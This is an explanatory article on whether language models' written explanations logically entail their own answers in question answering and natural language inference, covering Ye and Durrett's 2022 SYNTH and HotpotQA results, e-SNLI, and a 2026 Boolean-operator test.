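# Whether language models' explanations entail their own answers in question answering and natural language inference

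## Explanations, answers and what it means for one to entail the other

A large language model can answer a question about a passage and explain its answer, but the explanation does not always support the answer. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's InstructGPT was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT gave the dates of birth stated in the passage, June 12, 1835 for Atzerodt and December 29, 1808 for Johnson, but then answered "George Atzerodt", who was twenty-six years younger according to those dates.

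A text entails a statement if a reader who accepts the text must also accept the statement. On a looser, everyday standard, it is enough that the reader would accept it. Anyone who accepts the two dates must accept that Johnson was older, so the explanation entails the answer that InstructGPT did not give. Mistakes like this were not rare in models of that time. On one set of simple questions, about a third of InstructGPT's explanations failed to entail the answers that followed them. A reader can find such mistakes from the output alone, without knowing the right answer.

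### The two tasks

In the question answering tasks discussed here, the model gets a short passage and a question about it. Many of the questions are multi-hop, meaning the answer requires combining two or more stated facts. Ye and Durrett built one set of these questions from templates. In one of their passages, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Kevin and Danielle are students, and Matthew and Thomas are plumbers. The question is "Who hangs out with a student?" The answer is Mary, which a reader can only work out by combining two facts, that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student.

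In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for the pair. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives the example of a premise about a woman talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. The hypothesis that she is on the phone is labelled "entailment". The hypothesis that she is walking her dog is "neutral", since the premise leaves it open, and the hypothesis that she is sleeping is "contradiction". The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. To build it, Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (*A large annotated corpus for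 learning natural language inference*, 2015).

Entailment comes up twice in NLI. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The model's explanation may also entail, or fail to entail, the label the model chose, even when that label is "neutral" or "contradiction". An explanation entails "neutral" if a reader who accepts it would agree that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

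### Explanations from annotators, then from models

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provided the first large set of explanations for NLI by adding them to SNLI. The researchers showed crowdworkers a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and asked them to highlight the words that mattered and then write an explanation using at least half of those words. In one example, the premise described a child on a swing with a woman behind her, and the hypothesis was that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker wrote that "child" does not imply daughter and "woman" does not imply mother. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and close to 20% on entailment pairs, where workers often gave only one of several reasons or repeated the premise.

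The same researchers trained networks to write explanations in two different orders. In one design, a network chose a label and then generated an explanation for it. In the other, a network generated the explanation first, and a second network chose the label without seeing the premise or the hypothesis. Putting the explanation first lowered label accuracy slightly (81.7% for the better version, against 84.0%) but produced better explanations. Hand grading of a small sample rated 64% of them correct, against 35%. The explanation-first design depended on e-SNLI explanations usually revealing the label, and a network that read only the human-written explanation recovered the label 96.8% of the time. Some explanations, however, fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and equally well why the same premise contradicts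 "There is no person in the park".

Prompting removed the need to train a network to write explanations. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model some worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the usual number of examples as 10 to 100. If every worked example contains an explanation, the model will write one for the new case too. Ye and Durrett used between 6 and 32 examples, roughly as many as would fit in the prompt.

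Their prompts put the explanation either before or after the answer. In explain-then-predict, the worked example about Mary first gives the reason, that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, and then the answer, Mary. In predict-then-explain, the example begins with "Mary", followed by "because" and the same reason.

Whether the answer or the explanation comes first determines which can influence the other. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Let x be the prompt, a the answer and e the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the model generates the answer from p(a | x) and then the explanation from p(e | x, a). Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so the answer is complete before the explanation begins and the explanation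 cannot change it. Explanations in the worked examples can still affect the answer because they are part of x. In explain-then-predict, the model generates the explanation from p(e | x) and then the answer from p(a | x, e), so the explanation may shape the answer, but the answer need not follow from it. The Atzerodt output was in this order, and the model had already written both dates when it produced the wrong name.

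### The four models of 2022

Ye and Durrett ran both orders on four models:

- OPT-175B, from Meta AI, has 175 billion parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, trained it to match GPT-3 roughly and offered researchers access to it on request.
- GPT-3 (davinci) is OpenAI's base model, trained to predict the next token and nothing more.
- InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) is davinci after further training on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs to which human raters had given the top score.
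- text-davinci-002 had the same kind of further training, but on top of code-davinci-002, a model whose training data included a great deal of computer code.

The descriptions of the last two come from *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), which Ye and Durrett did not have. They found that explanations clearly helped text-davinci-002 on all three of their datasets, while the other models gained little or got worse. But they declined to draw scientific conclusions from text-davinci-002 because nobody had described how it was made. Even with the lineage known, a difference between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 could come from the change of base model, from changes in later training, or from both. The name InstructGPT can also mislead, because OpenAI said that the versions it served to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method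 from the one in its InstructGPT paper. A LessWrong contributor pointed out this remark in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* scheduled all three OpenAI models in this list for withdrawal on January 4, 2024. Outsiders can no longer rerun the 2022 tests on them.

### How strict a standard

In formal semantics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every interpretation in which A is true, so one conceivable situation with A true and B false rules out entailment. Poliak contrasts this definition with the one used for NLI. NLI datasets have always used a looser definition. The guidelines for an early one told annotators to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)". In e-SNLI, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" counts as entailing that he is touching a truck. Most people would agree, but a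 man can lean over a truck without touching it.

Poliak reports that some critics think "entailment" is the wrong word for this looser relation. Poliak would have chosen "inference" if the field could start over. The choice between a strict and a loose definition affects how explanations are judged, because explanations leave things out. Under a strict definition, the two dates in the Atzerodt explanation do not entail that Johnson was older unless someone adds the rule that whoever was born earlier is older. Readers already know that rule, but a logic program has to be given it. A strict check treats each unstated step as a gap, so it will fail explanations that readers find adequate. A loose check lets the judge fill the gaps from common knowledge, and two judges may fill them differently. Rates of entailment from studies with different standards are therefore not directly comparable.

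Ye and Durrett tested whether a human reader would see the answer as following from the explanation. For the templated questions, they could replace the human with fixed rules.

Either standard is easy to meet, because an explanation that merely repeats the answer entails it. Camburu and colleagues found that some of their crowdworkers had written little more than that the premise implies the hypothesis. They searched for such stock phrases and had 11% of the explanations written again.

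### Consistency, factuality, faithfulness

Ye and Durrett call an explanation consistent when it entails the answer given with it. They liken consistency to plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as being convincing with regard to the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The likeness is only partial. Another of Ye and Durrett's examples asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's best-known manga has. The passage gives 24 for that manga, "Seito Shokun!", and 64 for a decoy title. InstructGPT wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters and answered 64. The explanation won't convince a reader who has the passage, but it is consistent, because anyone who accepted it would have to accept the answer.

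The explanation is not factual, because the passage, or in NLI the premise, does not support it. Factuality is judged against the text the model was given, even if that text is false. The passage about Atzerodt contained a decoy sentence saying that Tim Minchin was President of the United States, and an explanation that repeated it would count as factual. The notion fits NLI less well, because a good explanation can rely on general knowledge that the premise neither contains nor contradicts, such as "Not every person is a girl" as a reason for a "neutral" label.

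An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can have either without the other.

The small invented programs below show that some of the three properties can hold without the others. Each program receives the passage about Mary and Danielle and the question of who hangs out with a student.

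| Output | How the program arrived at the name | Consistent | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James, because Thomas is a student and James hangs out with Thomas | It drew a name by lot | Yes | No | No |
| Mary, because Kevin is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle | It drew a name by lot | No | Yes | No |
| James, because Thomas is a baker and James hangs out with Thomas | It misread "plumber" as "baker" and searched for a baker's companion | No | No | Yes |
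| Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle | It drew a name by lot, then looked for sentences to go with it | Yes | Yes | No |

The second program gives the right answer with an explanation that does not support it. Both facts in the explanation are in the passage, but they concern different people and are not connected. This is a milder failure than the Atzerodt case, where the explanation supported a different answer.

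A reader who compares the fourth output with the passage will find nothing wrong. The output is false only as an account of how the program worked, which cannot be seen in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also doubt that explanations of real models can be completely faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. The table can give a plain yes or no only because its programs are so simple. Whether a consistent explanation is at least some evidence about what produced the answer is a separate question, which depends more on causes than on wording.

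### Two other things called consistency

Researchers also use "consistency", or "self-consistency", for agreement among repeated samples. They ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the decoding, and count how often it gives the same answer. A model could name Atzerodt in all ten of ten samples, each time after giving the same two dates. Its answers would agree perfectly, but none of the explanations would entail the answer.

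Consistency can also mean that explanations for different inputs agree with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, call two explanations inconsistent if they contradict each other about the same context. In their example, a model answers two questions about one image. Asked whether there is an animal in the image, it answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether a Husky is visible, it answers no, because there is no dog. Each explanation entails its own answer, so both are consistent in Ye and Durrett's sense. The contradiction also doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question but not the other, in which case both explanations accurately report what happened.

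Camburu and colleagues looked for such clashes in an NLI model trained on e-SNLI. They altered the model's explanations to contradict the originals, for instance by deleting a "not", and trained a second network to propose hypotheses that might lead the model to generate the contradictory versions. Starting from the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set, they found 540 distinct pairs of clashing explanations and judged that about 443 of these involved realistic hypotheses.

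Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, developed a faster search for contradictory explanations and applied it to stronger models. Given a premise about a man on a dirt bike, one of these models explained one label with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and another with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". Jang and colleagues also had people rate whether each explanation justified its answer, which is close to what Ye and Durrett mean by consistency. On a set of commonsense questions, the model WT5-base scored higher on these ratings than the model CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it also contradicted itself more often. The search found contradictions on only 0.95% of the questions for WT5-base and 0.42% for CAGE.

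## Exact checks on synthetic questions

The question about who hangs out with a student comes from the dataset that Ye and Durrett call SYNTH. Every passage and question in SYNTH follows a fixed pattern, and nearly every explanation the models wrote does too, so a program can decide whether an explanation entails its answer without a human judge.

### Passages without shortcuts

A SYNTH passage has four chains of two sentences each, "A [verb] B" and "B is [profession]". Ye and Durrett drew the names at random from a pool of 50. For each passage they picked two verbs and two professions, each from a pool of 30, and gave every chain a different combination of verb and profession. In the passage about Mary, Christopher agrees with a student, Tiffany agrees with a plumber, Mary hangs out with a student and James hangs out with a plumber. Only one chain matches both the verb and the profession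 in the question, so the question has exactly one answer.

Because the chains are symmetric, a model that completes only half of the solution still has to guess. A model that looks only for the verb will find Mary and James and have to choose between them. A model that looks only for students will find Kevin and Danielle, and then have to choose between Christopher and Mary. Either model will be right about half the time, and Durrett also puts the accuracy of surface heuristics at 50% in *CS388*, a set of lecture slides on natural language processing. With no explanations in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 49.5% of the questions correctly and InstructGPT 54.8%, so neither did much better than a model that finds the right verb and then guesses. OPT did worse, at 40.5%, and text-davinci-002 better, at 72.0%.

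The task is not hard in itself. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, reached nearly 100% accuracy after training on about 500 examples, though it could not get past 50% with only 16. The large models also had 16 worked examples in their prompts, and Ye and Durrett tested them on 250 questions.

### The rule

Every question has the form "Who V₁ P₁?", where V₁ is a verb and P₁ a profession. The explanation has the form "N₁ is P₂ and N₂ V₂ N₃", where the Ns are names, and the answer is a single name, N₄. A program extracts these pieces by matching the text against the pattern. It counts the explanation as consistent if and only if all four of these hold:

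- N₁ = N₃: the person with the profession is also the person at the end of the verb sentence.
- N₂ = N₄: the person at the start of the verb sentence is the answer.
- P₂ = P₁: the profession is the one in the question.
- V₂ = V₁: the verb is the one in the question.

The explanation is factual if and only if "N₁ is P₂" and "N₂ V₂ N₃" both appear word for word in the passage. The program checks consistency without using the passage, and neither check uses the correct answer.

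Without the requirements on the verb and the profession, an explanation could answer a different question and still pass. Suppose a model reads the passage about Mary, writes "Kevin is a student and Christopher agrees with Kevin", and answers "Christopher". Both sentences are in the passage, so the explanation is factual. Kevin is N₁ and N₃, Christopher is N₂ and N₄, and "student" matches the question. But V₂ is "agrees with" and V₁ is "hangs out with", so the program marks the explanation as inconsistent. A human reader would reach the same verdict, because Christopher agreeing with a student is no reason to think that he hangs out with one.

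A real GPT-3 output broke the rule at a different point. The slides *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye, 2023) show a passage in which Angela helps Jessica, who is a farmer, and Christopher helps Kelly, who is a chef. Asked who helps a farmer, GPT-3 wrote "Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly" and answered "Christopher". The verb and profession are right and both statements are true of the passage, but N₁ is Jessica and N₃ is Kelly, so nothing connects the farmer to the person Christopher helps.

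Ye and Durrett give another explanation for the same passage and wrong answer, "Kelly is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly". Changing one name reverses both verdicts. The explanation now entails the answer, but it is false because Kelly is a chef.

The rule also excludes empty explanations, which were a concern in building e-SNLI. "The answer is Christopher because Christopher helps a farmer" would entail the answer in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fit the pattern because it doesn't name the farmer.

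### Four models, two orders

The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each check, out of 250 for each model and order. "Explanation first" means explain-then-predict, and "answer first" means predict-then-explain.

| Model | Consistent, explanation first | Consistent, answer first | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2 | 81.2 | 77.2 | 64.0 |
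| GPT-3 | 64.8 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| InstructGPT | 64.8 | 95.2 | 72.8 | 51.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 83.2 |

All four models were less consistent when they wrote the explanation first. InstructGPT gave 88 inconsistent explanations out of 250 in that order and 12 when it wrote the answer first. The smallest gap, 11.2 points for text-davinci-002, is too large to be explained by the choice of 250 test questions. It could depend partly on the worked examples, because Ye and Durrett scored explanations from only one set of examples for each row. They did vary the examples when measuring accuracy, and text-davinci-002's accuracy with the explanation first had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across sets.

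Ye and Durrett conclude that the models tend to write consistent explanations, citing consistency rates above 80% on all three of their datasets "with the right prompt structure". On SYNTH, that means putting the answer before the explanation. With the explanation first, three of the four models were below 65%.

Their conclusion that instruction tuning, the further training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, made explanations more factual holds only when the explanation comes before the answer. In that order, factuality rose from 59.2% to 72.8% while consistency stayed at 64.8%. When the answer came first, factuality did not change and consistency rose by 12 points.

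What did the failures look like? The published percentages allow a partial answer, since an explanation that is both consistent and factual must come with the right answer: only one chain in the passage fits the question. Ye and Durrett report how often the answer was right, how often the explanation was consistent, and how often the two agreed (right and consistent, or wrong and inconsistent). For text-davinci-002 with the explanation first, these figures are 86.0%, 85.2% and 84.8%. The share of outputs that were both right and consistent is then

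(86.0 + 85.2 + 84.8 − 100) / 2 = 78.0%.

So at most 78.0% of the explanations were both consistent and factual. Since 91.6% were factual, at least 13.6% were true of the passage but did not entail the answer. These made up nearly all of the 14.8% that were inconsistent. By the same arithmetic, 35.2% of InstructGPT's explanations were inconsistent and at least 26.8% were inconsistent but factual. For GPT-3, the figures were 35.2% and at least 22.8%. When these models explained before answering and gave an inconsistent explanation, they had mostly copied two sentences correctly from the passage that did not together entail the answer.

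OPT's figures fail the same check. When OPT gave the explanation first, 77.2% of its explanations were factual and 47.2% were consistent, so at least 24.4% must have been both. Yet only 18.0% of its outputs were both right and consistent. When it gave the answer first, at least 45.2% of its explanations must have been factual and consistent, but it answered only 39.6% of the questions correctly. Either the scoring of OPT's outputs departed from the published rule or some of the figures are wrong, so OPT's row is less trustworthy than the other three.

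### Why explaining first lowers entailment

A likely reason is that a model that has already answered can copy most of its explanation. In one output that Ye and Durrett print, the question is who calls a governor, and the model has answered "Tiffany". To pass the consistency rule, the explanation must contain "governor", "Tiffany" and "calls", which are all in the text already, and any other name, used twice. The model wrote "Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas". This entails the answer, but only because the model wrongly made Nicholas a governor. In the passage, Tiffany does call Nicholas, but he is a musician. The right answer was Matthew, who calls Richard.

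When the model writes the explanation first, it has no answer to copy. The worked examples teach it to begin with a person who has the right profession, but every passage has two such people. In the passage about farmers, they are Jessica and Tiffany. If the model begins with "Tiffany is a farmer", it can't finish the explanation both truthfully and consistently, because Matthew blames Tiffany and nobody helps her. To avoid this, it would have had to solve the problem before writing the first name. The model can also fail after choosing the right person. GPT-3 began correctly with "Jessica is a farmer" and then needed the one sentence in which someone helps Jessica. Instead it wrote "Christopher helps Kelly", which has the right verb but the wrong people.

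If this account is right, putting the answer first should make explanations more consistent and less factual, because a wrong answer will tend to produce a false explanation that fits it. The table shows both changes in all four models. For InstructGPT, consistency rose 30.4 points and factuality fell 21.2 points.

InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 answered more accurately when they explained first, even though their explanations more often failed to entail their answers in that order. Averaged over several sets of worked examples, InstructGPT was right 58.5% of the time with the explanation first and 53.6% with the answer first, while text-davinci-002 was right 86.9% and 81.1% of the time. GPT-3 and OPT were more accurate when they answered first.

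### Swapping the two sentences

Ye and Durrett also tested explanations with the two statements in reverse order. The worked examples now used "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student" instead of "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". They thought the new order might make the chain of reasoning easier to follow. They tested it on GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, but not OPT.

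Consistency rose to between 97.6% and 100% for all three models, whether the explanation or the answer came first. The table compares the two sentence orders in explain-then-predict.

| Model | Consistent: original, swapped | Factual: original, swapped | Right answers: original, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.8, 98.4 | 59.2, 53.6 | 47.1, 48.0 |
| InstructGPT | 64.8, 97.6 | 72.8, 53.6 | 58.5, 50.6 |
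| text-davinci-002 | 85.2, 100 | 91.6, 79.6 | 86.9, 75.3 |

The swap almost eliminated inconsistent explanations without improving the models' performance on the task. Text-davinci-002's explanations all entailed their answers, but its accuracy fell by 11.6 points, most of the way back to the 72.0% it scored without explanations. InstructGPT's accuracy fell to about what a model can get by matching the verb and guessing.

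The wording of the swapped explanations suggests why, since they begin with the answer. A model that writes "Mary" as the first word of its explanation has picked Mary before writing anything about Danielle or students, so it predicts before it explains, despite the explain-then-predict format. Every link after that is easy to make. The second sentence begins with the name that ended the first. The verb and the profession come from the question, whether or not the profession is true of that person.

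One of Ye's slides shows this error. In the passage, Jonathan hangs out with Stephanie, an engineer, and Angela hangs out with Tiffany, a nurse. The question is who hangs out with a nurse, so the right answer is Angela. GPT-3 wrote "Jonathan hangs out with Stephanie and Stephanie is a nurse" and answered "Jonathan". It had found one of the two people who hang out with someone and then made up the profession that the question required.

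An early choice of answer would also explain why, with the swapped sentences, it hardly mattered whether InstructGPT explained or answered first. Its explanations were factual 53.6% of the time when it explained first and 52.8% when it answered first, compared with 72.8% and 51.6% for the original sentences. An early choice can't fully explain text-davinci-002's results. With the swapped sentences, its explanations were factual less often when it explained first than when it answered first (79.6% against 86.0%), and its answers were also less accurate (75.3% against 80.5%).

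Much of the failure therefore comes from the prompt format. On the same task, 35.2% of InstructGPT's explanations failed to entail its answer with the original sentence order, and 2.4% failed with the sentences swapped. The often-repeated finding that a third of its explanations did not support their answers holds for only one way of writing the examples. The gap between models also depends on sentence order. Text-davinci-002 was 20 points more consistent than InstructGPT with the original order and 2.4 points more consistent with the swapped order.

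But a change of format that removes inconsistent explanations may lead to more false ones. As InstructGPT's inconsistent explanations disappeared, its false ones rose from 27.2% to 46.4%. This is worse for readers who see the output but not the passage, because they can notice when the names in an explanation don't link but can't tell that an explanation is false if it fits the answer.

Ye and Durrett also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the original explanations, which made little difference to accuracy on SYNTH. GPT-3 went from 47.1% to 48.6% and InstructGPT from 58.5% to 58.0%, changes well within the spread between sets of examples.

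### The Novel Operator Test

Durrett notes in slides made after the 2022 experiments that modern models are very good at SYNTH. An exact check on newer models needs longer chains or less familiar material, and the Novel Operator Test of April 2026 has both. Its questions use Boolean logic, in which every statement is true or false and an operator such as AND combines two statements into a third. The prompt defines each operator with a truth table, which lists the result for every combination of inputs.

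Some of the operators are familiar, such as AND, OR and IF-THEN. Others have invented names and unfamiliar truth tables. BLIF, for instance, gives True only when its left input is True and its right input is False. ZENT also has an invented name, but its truth table is the same as that of XOR, or "exclusive or", which gives True when exactly one input is True. By comparing ZENT with XOR, the test's designers could tell whether a strange name alone would cause a model to make mistakes.

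A question chains several applications together, and its depth is the number of applications. At depth 2, a model might be given A = True, B = False and C = True and asked to evaluate (A BLIF B) BLIF C. A BLIF B is True, so the second application is True BLIF True, which is False. A program can check each step against the table and compare the last step with the model's declared answer, without any judgement about wording. If the last step gives True but the model declared False, the reasoning does not entail the answer.

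The designers tested five models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, at depths up to 10, with up to 8,100 problems each. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini answered at least 99% of questions correctly at depths 5 to 10, although GPT-4o did much worse on some operators at depth 2. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had more trouble with the invented operators, but its wrong answers contained little reasoning to check. On an operator called QUEX at depth 9, they averaged two tokens, compared with 340 for its correct answers.

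The failures relevant to entailment came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which made 31 errors at depth 7. In each one, all seven steps were correct and led to True, but Claude answered False. Ten of the errors were on ZENT and none were on XOR, though the two have the same truth table.

The pattern also appeared in chains of depth 3, 5 and 7 that mixed different operators, where Claude made 19 errors, 17 of them with correct steps. But on the unmixed chains, the dip at depth 7 was gone by depth 8. The designers suggest that chains first become too long at depth 7 for Claude to extract the answer reliably, and that Claude may work more cautiously on longer ones. That is a guess made to fit the dip, and a failure caused by length would more likely get worse at depth 8.

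In a follow-up experiment, the designers had Claude re-read its own output, and it corrected all 31 errors. In another, they replaced the standard prompt with a form that made Claude look up each step. The form asked for the innermost expression, the matching row of the truth table and the result. It carried that result into the next step and ended with a line for the final answer. On a fresh set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors of the same kind with the standard prompt and none with the form. Changing the randomness of the decoding did not affect the errors.

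The designers conclude that Claude reasoned soundly and failed only in producing the output. This can be right only if the answer came after the steps, which is doubtful because the standard prompt told the model to answer with only "True" or "False". Claude's wrong outputs nonetheless ran to about 348 tokens. It may have worked through the steps before answering, or it may have answered first, as instructed, and then justified its answer.

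There is indirect evidence that GPT-4o put its answer last. In an early run, the designers cut off every output at 256 tokens, and GPT-4o scored 44% on ZENT at depth 5, compared with 100% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. The shorter limit would not have lowered the score so much if the answer had come first. So the standard prompt did not always produce an answer at the start, and Claude, too, may have worked through the problem before answering.

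Other details fit better with Claude guessing before it did the work. A habit of guessing "False" would produce errors only on questions whose answer is True, and all 31 errors were on such questions. Slips in reporting a finished calculation could be equally one-sided, but there is less reason to expect that. The form's success does not show which explanation is right, because the form both made Claude look up each step and put the answer line after the last one.

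If the answer came last, the 31 errors are remarkable, because Claude wrote a correct calculation ending in True and then gave the opposite answer when it only had to repeat the result. The designers' account would hold, and having a correct derivation in the text would not be enough to make a model draw the conclusion. The re-reading experiment would then suggest that the failure was temporary, since Claude could read the same text correctly a moment later.

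If Claude gave its answer before the steps, the answer did not depend on them. Claude would have guessed, then calculated correctly without revising the guess. The explanations are just as inconsistent, because the steps still do not entail the answer, but the order would explain why. It would also explain both follow-up results, since each follow-up gave Claude the worked steps before it had to answer. Having the steps first can greatly improve accuracy. On an invented operator called TARN at depth 2, GPT-4o scored 33% with outputs averaging eight tokens, and 100% when the designers told it to show its reasoning and then state its answer.

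If Claude gave its answer early, it also behaved differently from the models of 2022. When InstructGPT answered first, its explanations were consistent 95.2% of the time but factual only about half the time, because it tended to write an explanation that fitted whatever it had answered. Claude would instead have calculated without adjusting the result to fit its answer, and so contradicted itself. Such a contradiction is more useful for catching wrong answers. The position of "False" in each of the 31 outputs would show which account is right.

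### What a fixed pattern leaves out

A program applies the same rule to every output, and anyone with the outputs can rerun it and get the same rate. The inconsistent figures for OPT were found only because the rule is exact enough for the figures to be checked by arithmetic. No such calculation could expose a mistake in a set of human ratings, because judges can reasonably disagree about whether to accept an explanation.

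Programs can also check far more outputs than people can read, so it is practical to track the same measure before and after training. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) compared the validity of models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step text before the final answer, with the accuracy of their solutions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, raised accuracy but did not make the traces more valid. Trace validity is different from whether an explanation entails its answer, but the result resembles the sentence swap on SYNTH, where the quality of explanations and answers also did not change together.

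Exact checks require artificial language. If a model explained its answer, Mary, by writing "Danielle is a student and Danielle hangs out with Mary", most readers would accept the explanation, because hanging out is mutual. The SYNTH program would reject it, because N₂ is Danielle and the answer is Mary. It would also mark the explanation as non-factual, because the passage has the names in the opposite order. "Mary spends time with Danielle, who is at university" would not match the pattern at all. These limits did little harm in 2022, when the models had 16 examples of the pattern to imitate and nearly always followed it. The rule would need rewriting for a model that wrote explanations in its own words.

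The Novel Operator Test avoids the problem by using truth tables, in which words have only their defined meanings. Ordinary NLI can't do this because its words carry their everyday meanings. Given a premise about a woman looking through a microscope and the hypothesis that she is observing something, GPT-3 explained that anyone looking through a microscope is observing something. This is a good reason, but a judge has to know what people do with microscopes to see that it supports the label. Ye and Durrett wrote no rule for such explanations and read them one by one.

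## Human judgements on multi-hop questions and sentence pairs

Ye and Durrett read 750 of InstructGPT's outputs and judged whether each explanation entailed its answer. Five hundred of the outputs were answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The explanation came first in half of these and the answer came first in the other half. The remaining 250 outputs were labels for sentence pairs from e-SNLI, all with the answer first. Ye and Durrett did not judge the explanations of OPT, GPT-3 or text-davinci-002 on either dataset.

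### The HotpotQA sample

The questions came from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, which adds paragraphs meant to mislead the model. The outputs about George Atzerodt and Yōko Shōji come from it. For each question, Ye and Durrett gave InstructGPT two paragraphs that it needed and two decoys, and cut them down to the relevant sentences so that six worked examples would fit in the prompt. They wrote the explanations in those examples themselves. One question asks for the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. The explanation first identifies him as Keith Murdoch and then gives his birth year, 1885.

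To make the test harder, they first ran the model without explanations on 1,000 questions. They then randomly drew 125 questions it had answered correctly and 125 it had got wrong. An ordinary sample would presumably have contained more questions the model could answer. The model would probably have written fewer inconsistent explanations for that sample, since these came mostly with wrong answers.

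The table gives percentages of 250 outputs.

| Dataset and order | Consistent | Factual | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 91.2 | 79.6 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 82.0 | 69.2 | 54.0 |
| e-SNLI, answer first | 98.8 | not judged | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, InstructGPT gave 45 inconsistent explanations when it answered first and 22 when it explained first. The order had the opposite effect on SYNTH, where InstructGPT was far more consistent when it answered first.

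The worked examples suggest why. In the example about Murdoch, the second sentence begins with the name introduced in the first, and the explanation ends with the answer, so a model that explains first only has to repeat what it has just written. Comparison questions like the one about Atzerodt are harder, because the model still has to compare two dates. A model that answers first has to find facts that lead to the answer it has already given, and if that answer is wrong, the passage may not contain any. The model can then change a fact or contradict itself, which would explain why factuality and consistency both fell.

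One of InstructGPT's explanations was consistent with its answer but not factual. The question asks for the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork for the single "Crestfallen". The passage names Yelena Yemchuk, a Ukrainian, and a decoy sentence describes someone else as a Croatian photographer. The model answered "Croatian" and explained that Yemchuk did the artwork and is Croatian.

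### The Cheshire Phoenix

In another output, InstructGPT gave an accurate explanation that contradicted its own answer. The question was where the basketball team that Mike DiNunno plays for is based. According to the passage, DiNunno plays for the Cheshire Phoenix, who are based in Ellesmere Port. Decoy sentences put two other teams in "Ellesmere city" and "Ellesmere harbour". The model answered "Cheshire Phoenix", but its explanation was that DiNunno plays for the Cheshire Phoenix and that the team is based in Ellesmere Port, which supports the answer "Ellesmere Port".

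The passage supports both reasons, and together they entail that the team is based in Ellesmere Port. The model instead answered with the team's name, which completes only the first of the question's two steps, finding who DiNunno plays for. It seems to have stopped after that step when it answered, and then to have written out both steps correctly in its explanation, when it could no longer change the answer.

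A program that only checked whether the answer appears in the explanation would have passed this output, because "Cheshire Phoenix" appears there twice. A person can see that Cheshire Phoenix is a team, not a place, and can find the right answer in the explanation.

On SYNTH, an explanation that is both factual and consistent always comes with the right answer, but on HotpotQA human judges rated some explanations as both even though the answer was wrong. When InstructGPT wrote its explanation before its answer, it got 95 of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Ye and Durrett's figures imply that 76 of those wrong answers had consistent explanations and 47 had factual ones, so at least 28 had explanations that were both. They print no example. Some of these explanations may have repeated decoy sentences, which count as factual because they are in the passage. In others, the judges may have accepted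 a looser link between explanation and answer than the SYNTH rule would allow.

### What entails a label

In NLI, an explanation has to support a label, which is itself a claim about entailment. Ye and Durrett's prompts call the three labels "True" (entailment), "False" (contradiction) and "Neither" (neutral). An explanation that only makes the hypothesis seem doubtful does not entail "False".

How much an explanation has to cover depends on the label. For entailment, Camburu and colleagues asked the e-SNLI crowdworkers to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For the other two labels, they accepted a single reason. One conflict is logically enough for a contradiction. For "Neither", one gap between the sentences shows that the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but the reader must also see that the premise does not contradict it. In one pair, a woman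 in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the hypothesis is that the toddler is walking near his grandmother. The annotator's explanation, that the woman may not be his grandmother, covers both points because "may not be" suggests that she also may be.

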